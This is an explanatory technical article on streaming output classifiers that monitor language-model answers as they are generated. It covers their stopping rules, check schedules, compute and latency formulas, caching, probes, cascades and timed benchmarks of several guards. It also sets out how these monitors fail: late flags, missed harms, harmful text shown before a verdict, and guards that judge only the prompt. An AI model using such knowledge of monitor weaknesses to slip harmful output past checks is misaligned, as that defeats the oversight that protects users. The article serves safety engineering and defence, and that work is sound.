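# Latency and compute cost of streaming output classifiers for language models

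## How guard models check a response while it is being written

A streaming output classifier is a model that reads the answer of another language model, the guarded model, while that model is still writing it, and can stop the answer midway. Companies use these classifiers as a second safeguard for cases where the guarded model's safety training fails. The classifier is one kind of guard, which is any model, or part added to a model, that judges whether text breaks a safety policy.

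A guard model can judge an answer most easily when it is complete, because the guard then has all the evidence. But people want to read an answer as the model writes it, so most chat products stream the text, showing it piece by piece. If the guard gives its verdict only at the end, the user may already have read the harmful part. If the product hides the answer until the verdict arrives, the user waits as long as they would without streaming. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives these two outcomes as the reason for checking during generation instead. This avoids both problems but requires running a second model alongside the first.

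### One request, step by step

When a user sends a question, the software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The guarded model processes all the prompt's tokens in one parallel pass, stores intermediate results for each of them in the key-value cache, and produces the first token of the answer. After that it generates one token at a time. Each step computes results only for the newest token and retrieves those for earlier tokens from the cache instead of recomputing them.

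Users notice two delays. Time to first token is the wait between sending the request and seeing the first piece of the answer. Step time is the time the model needs for each further token. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, write the total response time as the sum of the two, which for an answer of N tokens comes to:

total response time = time to first token + (N − 1) × average step time

Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft glossary for engineers, converts a step time of 50 milliseconds to 20 tokens a second, or roughly 900 English words a minute. At that speed, if the first token takes half a second, a 400-token answer takes 0.5 + 399 × 0.05, or about 20.5 seconds. With streaming, the user starts reading after half a second. Without it, the time to first token equals the total response time, so the user waits about 20.5 seconds to see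 any text.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard that runs in parallel with the model it checks. Both receive the prompt at the same time, and the surrounding software can end the conversation based on the prompt alone. Otherwise, the software forwards each new token to the guard as soon as the model generates it. After each token, the guard outputs the probability that the response so far is unsafe, and the software stops generation if that probability is at or above a threshold.

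Scores fluctuate from token to token, so guards use stopping rules that allow for some noise. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen Team's guard for partial text, requires two flagged tokens in a row. HaloGuard 2.0 stops a response when one token scores at least 0.975 or two successive tokens both score at least 0.70. Lenin and colleagues added the single-token condition to catch harmful answers only a few words long, which are too short for a rule that waits for a long run of high scores. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) let the operator choose how many harmful tokens, k, the guard must count before it stops the answer. A higher k reduces false alarms but misses more harm.

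In HaloGuard 2.0, the verdict is final once the rule fires, even if the text that follows is harmless. The application can then cut the answer off, replace the rest with a safe ending, or let the model finish and send the exchange for review.

### What the guard reads

The check that takes the least compute reads only the prompt, before the model starts to answer, but it is a poor guide to what the model will write. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and labelled the nearly 42,000 answers. The prompt and answer labels agreed only 50.46% of the time, and most of the disagreements were "malicious" prompts that got a safe answer. Some of the disagreement arises because part of the prompt collection uses "malicious" for attempts to override a model's instructions,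 not for requests for harmful content. The models also differed from one another, however "malicious" is defined. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven, so no label based on the prompt alone could have been right for every model on the rest.

Prompt checks also miss harmful responses to harmless prompts. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer begins to describe a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

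Whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for, so a guard that reads only the answer cannot classify it reliably. Exchange classifiers therefore judge the answer together with the prompt. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on their data and tested them with and without the answers. For four of them, the share of flags that were correct rose from 46–49% without the answers to 58–64% with them. The fifth, a version of Llama Guard, was almost useless without the answers but the best of the five with them. All five had been trained on prompts and answers together, so a classifier trained on prompts alone might have done better without the answers.

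A guard that sees the prompt can learn to judge the prompt and ignore the answer. This happened with HaloGuard 2.0, whose first training set rewarded that shortcut because about 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token. When tested on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, the guard classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Lenin and colleagues needed a second round of training, on about 106,000 answers designed to correct this. Besides being less accurate, a guard that relies on the prompt alone wastes computation, because it processes every token of the answer without using it in its verdict.

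### When the guard runs

A guard can check an answer once at the end, after each sentence or chunk, or after every token. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents each option as a list of positions at which the guard runs. For the 400-token answer above, assuming 20-token sentences, the options compare as follows.

| Schedule | Guard checks | Longest stretch of text between checks |
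|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1 | 400 tokens |
| Every chunk of 200 tokens | 2 | 200 tokens |
| Every sentence | 20 | 20 tokens |
| Every token | 400 | 1 token |

A single check at the end has the full context, but by then the guarded model has already generated the whole response, even if it is then blocked. Checking every token allows the earliest stop, but it needs one guard step per token, and many of the prefixes end mid-thought. SentGuard compromises by checking after each sentence. Fixed-size chunks are cruder but common in commercial software. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language-model applications, uses chunks of 200 tokens by default. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400 and a sentence that crosses the boundary stays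 whole. Smaller chunks give faster verdicts, but NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* warns that they risk missing violations spread over several chunks.

Early open guards followed the first schedule. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presented a guard that reads a conversation and writes "safe" or "unsafe", and some developers ran guards like this on unfinished text. Guards trained for partial text, such as Constitutional Classifiers and Qwen3Guard-Stream, became common from 2025. Li and colleagues point out that a guard made for finished text has to encode the whole prefix again at every check, while a guard made for streams can process just the newest token, which takes less compute.

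Guard models seem to lose little accuracy when they judge only part of an answer. The Qwen Team reported a loss of about two points on standard benchmarks, compared with their own guard for finished text. The classifiers of Mishra and colleagues reached 85–95% of their full-text detection quality with the first 30% of each answer. Li and colleagues came close to full-text accuracy after 18% of the tokens on average.

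These figures probably overstate somewhat how well early stopping works. In a test set of 813 unsafe answers used in *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), 91% were unsafe from the first sentence. Answers that start well and turn harmful late, like the one about pesticides, are hard for a guard that checks the text as it is written, and a benchmark of this kind contains few of them.

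### What the user sees in the meantime

Under a given checking schedule, the product can either show text at once and withdraw or cut it after a flag, or hold back each piece until the guard has cleared it. In the first case, the user may read unsafe text before the guard has judged it. Kavumba and colleagues call this period an exposure window.

NVIDIA and Amazon have chosen opposite defaults. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails shows text to the user before checking it. If a check then fails, the stream ends with an error message, and the application has to deal with any text the user has already received. Amazon's Bedrock holds text until it has been checked, which adds some delay to each piece, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Bedrock's alternative mode sends text immediately and blocks only what comes after a flag. That mode cannot mask sensitive personal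 information because the information would already be on the user's screen.

When a product shows text immediately, Gaikwad's rule applies: filters on the prompt add to the time to first token, and filters on the output add to the total response time. When the product holds text for checking, an output filter also lengthens the time to first token, because the user sees nothing until the first piece is complete and the guard has cleared it. This delay depends heavily on the size of the pieces, since checking sentence by sentence holds back much less text than checking in 200-token chunks.

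### Two errors that only streaming produces

Any guard can flag harmless text or miss harmful text. A guard that checks unfinished text can also act too early or too late because, as *FreoStream* (2026) notes, it lacks the tokens that the model has not yet generated. It may stop a response that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one only after the user has seen the harmful part. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Stopping the response there will cut off some chemistry lessons, while waiting for certainty will sometimes let the procedure through.

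The risk of wrongly flagging a safe answer grows with the number of checks, because each check is another chance to be wrong. Yu and colleagues measure this with a streaming false positive rate, which counts a safe answer as wrongly flagged if the guard flags any prefix of it. On their StreamSafe benchmark, WildGuard, a guard built for finished text, had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms) of 95.4 out of 100 on complete answers. When it checked the answers sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. The figure was only about 6% on another benchmark, XSTest, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the text. Yu and colleagues also made StreamSafe to train and test a competing guard. Still, a good score on finished answers doesn't ensure a low false positive rate on prefixes.

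Kavumba and colleagues sort unsafe answers by when the guard first flags them. Their largest guard flagged 92.6% on time, meaning before the end of the first unsafe sentence. It flagged 2.5% late and missed 4.9%. A product that shows text immediately could therefore display nearly all of the first unsafe sentence even when the guard flags the answer on time.

Most streaming guards look for the point at which the text has already become unsafe, so they may pass "To build a bomb, first you must" because it contains no instructions yet. A forecasting guard scores how harmful the likely continuations are. One would expect this to produce more false alarms, but the evidence is mixed. On harmless answers chosen for their alarming vocabulary, the largest forecasting guard tested flagged 4.5%, compared with 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size. The middle-sized one flagged 6.0%, compared with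 4.9% for a slightly larger Qwen guard.

### How researchers measure the cost

The usual summary measure for a guard is its compute overhead, meaning its computation or monetary cost as a percentage of the guarded model's. Researchers estimate overhead and delay in several ways that don't measure the same thing. Some calculate how many arithmetic operations a guard of a given size needs for a given number of tokens, which gives little information about waiting time. Laboratory timings give milliseconds per token or per check on particular hardware under a particular load. Simulated streams feed answers to the guard piece by piece and record when it would have flagged them or how long the text would have waited, usually with no live user. Estimates on real traffic account for how often ordinary requests trigger the parts of a system that use the most compute. Some of these estimates come from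 a shadow deployment, in which the developer runs a classifier on real conversations and records its verdicts without acting on them.

Gaikwad separates timings of the model alone from timings of the whole service, which include queues, identity checks and filters, and rules out comparing the two without first adjusting for the difference.

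## Calculating the extra compute and delay

The simplest estimate of the compute a guard adds uses only the sizes of the two models. To process a token, a language model multiplies nearly every parameter (a number learned in training) by some value and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token. The estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which used it to calculate how much computation training takes.

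Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google. If its 4-billion-parameter version guards its 27-billion-parameter version, the guard needs 8 billion operations per token and the guarded model needs 54 billion, so the compute overhead is 8/54, or about 15%. This percentage does not depend on the length of the exchange if both models process the prompt and the answer exactly once. It is lower if the guard processes only the answer.

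The 15% uses the round numbers in the models' names. Kaplan and colleagues count N without the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This suits a compute estimate because looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.2 billion and 25.6 billion parameters for the two models without embeddings, which lowers the overhead to 12.5%. To write text, the larger model also needs a final layer that scores each of about 262,000 possible next tokens, which takes another 2.8 billion operations. A guard with a token-level head needs only one score. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts two operations for each number in the token's internal vector for such a head, which comes to a few thousand. Including these final layers lowers the overhead to about 12%.

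All of these figures leave out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it. Its cost grows with the length of the text. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) gives the fuller formula:

operations per token = 2N + 4 × T × L × w

Here T is the number of tokens in the context, L the number of layers, and w the combined width of the attention heads. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a combined width of 4,096, according to a model printout in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025). With 1,000 tokens of context, attention would add about 1 billion operations, or 2%. With 32,768 tokens, it would add 33 billion, or about 65%, if every layer attended to the whole text. But five out of six layers in Gemma 3 attend to only the last 1,024 tokens, which reduces the addition to about 12%.

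Long contexts also tend to raise a small guard's percentage overhead, because attention becomes a significant share of compute at shorter context lengths in a small model. Kaplan and colleagues treat attention's compute as small while the context is shorter than about 12 times the width of the model's internal vectors. That threshold is about 64,500 tokens for a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B and 13,800 for one as wide as Gemma 3 1B.

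### Why the cache matters

The 15% figure also depends on the guard processing each token only once, which requires a key-value cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online engineering guide *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that without a cache, most of the work of generating a text grows with the square of its length. The same is true of a guard that checks an answer repeatedly without a cache.

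For a 500-token answer, a guard with a cache processes 500 tokens in total. A guard without one processes 1 token at the first check, 2 at the second, and so on up to 500, for a total of 500 × 501 / 2 = 125,250 tokens. Checking every 10 tokens reduces this to 10 + 20 + … + 500 = 12,750. For an answer of n tokens checked every k tokens, the total without a cache is n(n + k)/(2k).

An exchange classifier also has to read the prompt, and without a cache it rereads the prompt at every check. With a 1,000-token prompt, 50 checks add 50,000 token readings, about four times as many as the answer requires. The table shows the totals and the overhead for the 4-billion-parameter guard, using the 2N estimate.

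| What the guard processes | Readings of the answer | Including a 1,000-token prompt | Compute overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new token, with a cache | 500 | 1,500 | 15% |
| The whole text, every 20 tokens | 6,500 | 31,500 | 310% |
| The whole text, every 10 tokens | 12,750 | 62,750 | 620% |
| The whole text, every token | 125,250 | 625,250 | 6,200% |

Checking after every token takes no more arithmetic than a single check at the end if the classifier has a cache and a token-level head. Without a cache, this guard uses three times as much compute as the model it guards, even if it checks only every 20 tokens, or about once a sentence.

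*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images that reruns on the whole answer so far at each sentence boundary. This is practical because it gives its verdict in a single pass, without writing anything. A guard that reasons in writing first would need a new chain of reasoning at every check. The paper estimates that a chain of c tokens multiplies the compute per verdict by at least c + 1, but that counts each written token as a full pass over the text. With a cache, 200 tokens of reasoning about a 1,500-token exchange add only about 13% to the guard's operations. The delay is the larger problem, because the guard has to write those 200 tokens one after another. At 20 milliseconds each, the user would wait four seconds per check.

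*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an exchange classifier at Anthropic that checks the answer in batches of tokens. According to the paper, caching makes this practical. Caching works because each token in these models attends only to earlier tokens, so the stored results stay valid when new text is added. A classifier must reprocess the whole text at each check if it is built on a model like BERT, which reads in both directions, or if its software discards the cache between checks.

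The guard's cache also takes up memory. Going by Google DeepMind's figures, a context of 32,768 tokens needs a cache of 4.7 gigabytes for the 4-billion-parameter guard and 18.7 gigabytes for the 27-billion-parameter model it guards. At that length, the guard's cache is a quarter the size of the guarded model's, even though the guard needs only 12–15% as many operations.

### Probes

A linear probe needs no second model because it takes a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already computed. If it reads all L layers and each layer's vector has d numbers, it does L × d multiplications and about as many additions, or 2Ld operations per token. For Gemma 3 27B, with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with the 8 billion that Gemma 3 4B would need.

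These dimensions are wrong for Gemma 3 27B. Ji's printout shows 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which gives about 667,000 operations for the probe. The 46 layers match the older Gemma 2 27B, but its configuration file on Hugging Face lists a width of 4,608. The 4,096 is the combined width of Gemma 3's attention heads. With the correct dimensions, the probe needs about 12,000 times fewer operations than the 4-billion-parameter guard instead of 21,000 times fewer, which makes little difference to the argument. The probe adds about 0.001% to the guarded model's compute.

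### Cascades

A cascade saves computation by running the expensive guard on only part of the traffic. Every exchange goes through the first stage, and some also go through the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, write the average cost as:

total cost = first stage + escalation rate × second stage

They measure the escalation rate on harmless inputs only, because they assume that harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic.

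In one of the cascades in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the second stage uses about three times as much compute as the first, and the first stage escalates about 10% of traffic. If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.3 units. Running the second stage on everything would use 3 units, so the cascade reduces compute by 57%. The first stage accounts for 1/1.3, or 77%, of the cascade's compute.

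Once the escalation rate is this low, reducing it further helps little. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, the total would fall only from 1.3 units to 1. Reducing the first stage's compute helps much more. Replacing that stage with a probe that escalates the same 10% would bring the total to just over 0.3 units. A cascade stops saving compute when the escalation rate reaches 1 minus the ratio of the first stage's compute to the second's, which is 67% in this example.

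The formula treats all exchanges as equally long. If the escalated ones are twice as long as average, the second stage adds 0.6 units instead of 0.3. Operators should therefore measure the escalation rate in tokens rather than requests. The formula also assumes that the second stage processes each escalated exchange once. If it rereads the exchange at every later check, it uses more compute, as shown in the table above.

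### From operations to waiting time

The number of operations is a poor guide to how long a step takes, because the chip has to fetch every parameter from memory to generate one token, and this usually takes far longer than the arithmetic. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the example of Google's TPU v5e, which can do about 240 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. In a common number format, each parameter takes up two bytes, and it needs two operations when the chip serves a single answer, so the chip does only one operation per byte fetched. The arithmetic could therefore finish in about 1/240 of the time that fetching takes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the arithmetic units as idle during generation.

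The guide's formula for the shortest possible step, when the chip is writing only a few answers at once, is therefore about memory:

minimum step time = (number of answers × cache size + size of the parameters) / memory bandwidth

For a single answer with a short context, the cache is negligible. NVIDIA's H100 chip can read 3,350 gigabytes a second. Gemma 3 27B takes up 54 gigabytes, so its minimum step time is about 16 milliseconds. The 4-billion-parameter guard takes up 8 gigabytes, so its minimum is 2.4 milliseconds. This is 15% of Gemma's step time, the same as the ratio of their operations, because both bytes and operations are proportional to the number of parameters.

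Operators use the chip more efficiently by batching, which means generating many answers at once. As *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains, the chip fetches the parameters once per step for the whole batch but still reads each answer's cache separately. The gains therefore shrink as the batch grows. For Llama 2 13B on eight TPU chips with long contexts, *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that going from 1 answer to 16 raises the output from 201 to 788 tokens a second but lengthens each step from 5 to 20 milliseconds. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) measured the same pattern in three Qwen models. Larger batches produced more tokens a second, with diminishing returns, while each token took longer.

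The same 15% of extra operations can add very different amounts to the operator's costs. If the guarded model's chips have idle arithmetic units and spare memory, the guard may add less than 15%. If the operator reserves separate chips for the guard and they sit idle most of the time, it adds more. Buying one guard chip for every chip running the guarded model would double the number of chips, however few operations the guard needed.

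The minimum step time also tends to underestimate the actual time, particularly for small models on fast chips. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters writing one answer at a time. On an H100, one of them took 14.8 milliseconds per step, although fetching its data should have taken only about 4. On the much slower L4 chip, the same model came within about 20% of the minimum. Chen attributes the H100's gap to the time the CPU needs to start each of the many small calculations in a step. Recording the sequence of calculations once and replaying it removes most of this overhead. This made the step 1.26 times as fast, but it still took nearly 12 milliseconds, so the overhead explains only part of the gap.

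So a guard a tenth the size does not run in a tenth of the time. HaloGuard 2.0 has 0.8 billion parameters, so by the formula an H100 could run a step in about half a millisecond. Lenin and colleagues measured 22.2 milliseconds for a single answer, which is longer than Chen's step time for a model almost nine times the size. The two tests used different software, so the comparison is rough, but the fixed overhead is clearly much larger than the time needed to fetch the parameters.

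Lenin and colleagues also measured the guard checking 64 answers at once. Each step took 23.7 milliseconds, only 7% longer than for one answer. Dividing by 64 gives the figure in their abstract, 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer. Operators can use this throughput figure to work out how many chips they need, since it means one chip can check about 2,700 tokens a second. The delay for each answer is still 23.7 milliseconds, because every answer in the batch has to wait for the whole step to finish.

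### When a parallel guard adds delay

A guard on its own hardware can check one token while the guarded model generates the next. If the product holds each token until the guard has cleared it, the extra wait per token is:

extra wait = max(0, guard's step time − guarded model's step time)

As long as the guard's step is shorter than the guarded model's, the text appears at the same speed as without a guard. The only delay is at the start, while the guard reads the prompt and the first token. Kavumba and colleagues express the same condition as a ratio that must stay below 1, the guard's latency divided by the guarded model's.

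HaloGuard takes 22.2 milliseconds per token. If the guarded model generates a token every 50 milliseconds, the guard is idle more than half the time and adds no delay per token. If the model generates a token every 20 milliseconds, the guard falls another 2.2 milliseconds behind with each token and is 1.1 seconds late by the end of a 500-token answer.

A guard can keep this lag from building up by processing several waiting tokens in one pass. It can do this because, unlike the guarded model, it reads text that already exists. Two tokens take barely longer than one, since most of the time goes to fetching parameters and fixed overhead. Software that groups tokens this way can keep a slightly slow guard within a step or two of the model. The formula applies to software that runs one pass per token.

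For a guard that checks whole sentences or chunks, Yu and colleagues calculate the extra wait as the time a check takes minus the time the model needs to write the next chunk, or zero if the check is faster. At 50 milliseconds per token, a 20-token sentence takes one second to write. A check that takes 0.2 seconds finishes before the next sentence does, so only the last check adds 0.2 seconds, because the model has nothing left to write while it runs. If the model paused for every check, the checks would add five seconds to a 500-token answer of 25 sentences. A guard that rereads the whole text at every check has more to read each time, so it may keep up at first and fall behind in a long answer.

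Anything that speeds up the guarded model leaves less time for each check. In speculative decoding, a method that uses little compute predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model verifies them in one pass. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* says this can double the speed of generation. Doubling the speed of a model that takes 50 milliseconds per token would leave 25 milliseconds for each check, just enough for HaloGuard.

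The condition also assumes that neither model slows the other. If they share a chip, the time to fetch the guard's parameters is added to the time to fetch the guarded model's. For the two Gemma models on one H100, that would lengthen each step from 16.1 to 18.5 milliseconds. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports timings for another guard for streamed text, which added about 2.3 milliseconds per token to a model that needed 18.7 milliseconds without it. The total response time rose by about 12% at every prompt and answer length tested, and with a 1,000-token prompt the first token arrived after 127 milliseconds instead of 104. Work this short would have added no delay after the first token if it had run fully in parallel, so at least some of it must have held up the guarded model, either by running between its steps or by competing for the same chip.

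Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a cascade delays only the exchanges it escalates. When the second stage starts in the middle of an answer, it has no cache of the conversation, so it has to process the prompt and the text so far before it can classify the exchange. It can process those tokens in parallel, but the user still waits for that pass if the product holds text until the classification is done. A probe can score a token while the guarded model is still generating it, whereas a separate guard is always at least one pass behind.

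### What early stopping saves

Stopping a harmful answer early saves the computation for the rest of it. To compare this saving with the cost of the guard, one has to average it over all traffic:

saving = share of answers stopped × share of each stopped answer left unwritten × share of computation spent on answers

In a shadow deployment from December 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic's production classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic. Suppose the guard stops each flagged answer after the first tenth, saving 90% of the computation for that answer. With 1,000-token prompts and 500-token answers, a third of the model's computation goes to answers. Stopping the flagged answers early then saves 0.05% × 90% × 1/3, or 0.015%, of the guarded model's computation. A guard with a 15% overhead uses 1,000 times as much computation as it saves.

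The result would hold even if these assumptions changed considerably. An answer token takes more hardware time than a prompt token, because the model can process the prompt in parallel, so the operation count understates the saving. But the saving cannot exceed the share of traffic that the guard stops, and 0.05% is 300 times smaller than 15%. Anthropic's classifiers screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a guard with a broader policy would stop more answers. To break even under the assumptions above, it would have to stop about 43% of all answers, even counting the work the guard itself skips when an answer stops early. False alarms reduce the saving further, since a user whose harmless answer is cut off may send the request again.

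A probe is an exception because it uses so little compute. At 0.001% of the guarded model's operations, it would save as much compute as it uses if it stopped about one answer in 24,000. This holds only if the operator trusts the probe to stop answers by itself. If the probe instead passes 10% of traffic to the 4-billion-parameter guard for confirmation, the overhead rises to about 1.5%, or 100 times the compute saved.

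## Timed tests of guards that score every token

Between June 2025 and November 2026, four teams published guards that score every token: Streaming Content Monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, StreamGuard and HaloGuard 2.0. Each is a separate model that reads only text, so a company can use it with a model whose internals it cannot access. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also score every token, but Anthropic has not released them for others to time.

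### One pass, one score per token

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. A final layer normally turns the finished list into a score for every possible next token. A token-level head replaces that layer with a much smaller one. In HaloGuard 2.0, the list has 1,024 numbers, and the head multiplies it by two sets of 1,024 weights to get one score for "safe" and one for "unsafe".

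Because these models process text in one direction, the score for the 50th token of an answer depends only on the prompt and the first 50 tokens, so it rates the text up to that point. With a key-value cache, the guard computes the next score by processing only the 51st token.

A guard that writes out its label needs many more passes. According to Qwen's announcement, Qwen3Guard-Gen writes one line for the safety level, one for the category of harm and, for answers, one for whether the model refused. That is roughly a dozen tokens, and each needs its own pass through the whole model. The guard then has to return to the stored conversation, add the next token of the answer and write a new label. Lenin and colleagues dropped the written label used by their earlier guard, HaloGuard 1.0, because writing one at every token would multiply the computation by the label's length.

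*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip designed to run small models quickly, reports times for written verdicts on a competing chip, NVIDIA's B300. A 1.7-billion-parameter model writes 522.9 tokens a second for one user, so a 14-token verdict takes 26.8 milliseconds. Writing a verdict after every token of a 500-token answer would take the guard 13.4 seconds, compared with about one second for 500 single passes. The designers of the small-model chip benefit if the B300 looks slow, but the 14-to-1 ratio comes from the length of the verdict and would be similar on any chip.

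*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the two designs. The writing version received the whole answer so far after every 32 tokens, while the streaming version received one token at a time. The streaming version's total time grew almost in proportion to the length of the answer, and the writing version's grew much faster. The chart gives time only as a multiple of the writing version's first check, so it doesn't show how many milliseconds either version takes.

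The comparison also combines two savings, because the guard that writes a label had to reprocess the whole answer at every check as well as write the label. It would have done much better if it had kept its cache between checks.

### How the guards learn where harm begins

To train a token-level head, developers need a label for every token, but most public datasets label only whole answers. Copying the answer's label to each token would teach the guard that "The" is unsafe whenever it begins a harmful answer. The four teams avoided this problem in different ways.

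Li and colleagues used parts of speech to label the training tokens for their guard, Streaming Content Monitor. A language model first marked the harmful sentences in about 29,000 prompt–answer pairs. Within those sentences, the team labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and words such as prepositions as harmless. They also tried having GPT-4o-mini delete as few words as possible to make the text harmless, but found the results less reasonable when they checked them by hand. They built the guard on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. During training, an additional head classifies the complete answer, and the loss penalizes token scores that contradict that classification. The developers remove this head before use, so it adds no computation at run time.

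To label training data for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen Team searched for the first unsafe token in each answer. Several models continued the answer from each prefix, and Qwen3Guard-Gen classified the results. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, a much larger Qwen model classified the prefix using only the text so far. The team labeled the first token whose prefix failed both tests, and every token after it, as unsafe. The guard has one head for the prompt and one for the answer. Each outputs a risk level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm.

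To train StreamGuard, their forecasting guard, Kavumba and colleagues had four models each write four continuations of every prefix. A judge scored all 16 for harm, and the average became the training target. If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75, even if the original answer was still harmless at that point. Generating the continuations takes a lot of compute, but only during training. In use, StreamGuard makes one pass per token like the other guards, so forecasting adds nothing to its step time.

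Lenin and colleagues recorded the position of the first harmful character in each unsafe answer. They labelled everything before it safe and everything from it onward unsafe, and gave more weight to tokens within 16 tokens of that position. In their second round of training, they generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful text began.

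### Milliseconds per token

Published step times are available for StreamGuard and HaloGuard 2.0, both measured on NVIDIA H100 chips. Kavumba and colleagues started with 1,024 tokens already in the cache, timed the next 1,024 steps and averaged over 100 runs. Lenin and colleagues started with 512 tokens of prompt and policy text. The last column of the table converts each step time into the fastest stream the guard can keep up with if it makes one pass per token.

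| Guard | Parameters | Step time | Fastest stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard (Gemma 3) | 0.3 billion | 2.4 ms | 420 tokens/s |
| StreamGuard (Llama 3) | 1 billion | 3.2 ms | 309 tokens/s |
| StreamGuard (Gemma 3) | 1 billion | 3.7 ms | 271 tokens/s |
| StreamGuard (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 4.3 ms | 232 tokens/s |
| StreamGuard (Qwen3) | 1.7 billion | 4.9 ms | 203 tokens/s |
| StreamGuard (Llama 3) | 3 billion | 6.0 ms | 165 tokens/s |
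| StreamGuard (Llama 3) | 8 billion | 9.5 ms | 105 tokens/s |
| HaloGuard 2.0, one stream | 0.8 billion | 22.2 ms | 45 tokens/s |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 64 streams | 0.8 billion | 23.7 ms | 42 tokens/s |

Size explains only part of the differences in speed. The largest StreamGuard has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but takes only four times as long. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 version is slower than the 1-billion-parameter Llama version, probably because it has more layers and each layer adds a fixed delay before its calculations start.

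Kavumba and colleagues compared their guards with two generators, Llama 3 8B, which took 9.8 milliseconds per token, and Llama 3 70B, which took 99.2 on two H100s. Every guard was faster than both, but the 8-billion-parameter guard took 9.5 milliseconds, almost as long as the generator of the same size. A token-level head barely shortens each step, but it saves time because the guard needs one step per verdict instead of a dozen.

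The largest guard's margin against the 70B model would be smaller in a well-tuned service. The model's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, which two H100s can read in 21 milliseconds if they work in parallel, or 42 if they work one after the other. If the generator ran close to those limits, the guard's share of the generator's step would rise from 10% to between 23% and 45%, and the guard would still keep up easily. It barely keeps up with the 8B model, so any improvement that sped up only the generator would make the guard too slow. Kavumba and colleagues expect better software to speed up both.

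They also estimate how many extra tokens a user sees while the guard is still working on a harmful one:

extra tokens = guard's step time ÷ generator's step time, rounded up, − 1

The formula gives zero extra tokens for all their pairings. For HaloGuard 2.0 beside Llama 3 8B, the ratio would be 22.2 ÷ 9.8 = 2.3, which rounds up to 3, and subtracting one gives two extra tokens. But the formula assumes that a slow guard processes all its waiting tokens together in each pass. If HaloGuard ran one pass per token, it would have scored only 44 tokens by the time the generator had written 100.

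### HaloGuard's 0.37 milliseconds

The abstract of the HaloGuard 2.0 report gives a figure of 0.37 milliseconds per token, which is the duration of a 23.7-millisecond step divided by the 64 streams that share it. This measures compute time per token, not latency, so it doesn't show that HaloGuard 2.0 responds six times faster than the fastest StreamGuard, as it may seem to.

Each stream waits the full 23.7 milliseconds, so the guard as measured cannot keep up with a generator that produces more than about 42 tokens a second. Llama 3 8B produced 102 tokens a second in Kavumba and colleagues' test. With one pass per token, HaloGuard cannot keep up with even one stream at that speed, although its total throughput of 2,705 tokens a second would be enough for 26 of them. It can keep up with 64 streams that each run at 20 tokens a second. Together they produce 1,280 tokens a second, less than half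 of what the guard can process, and each verdict is ready well before the next token.

Lenin and colleagues did not use CUDA-graph capture, the technique Chen tested of recording a step's calculations and replaying them, but they expect it to reduce the single-stream time substantially. Their timings support this, since checking 64 times as many tokens made the step only 6.7% longer. Arithmetic must therefore take up a small part of the step with either 1 or 64 streams, so CUDA-graph capture should help in both cases.

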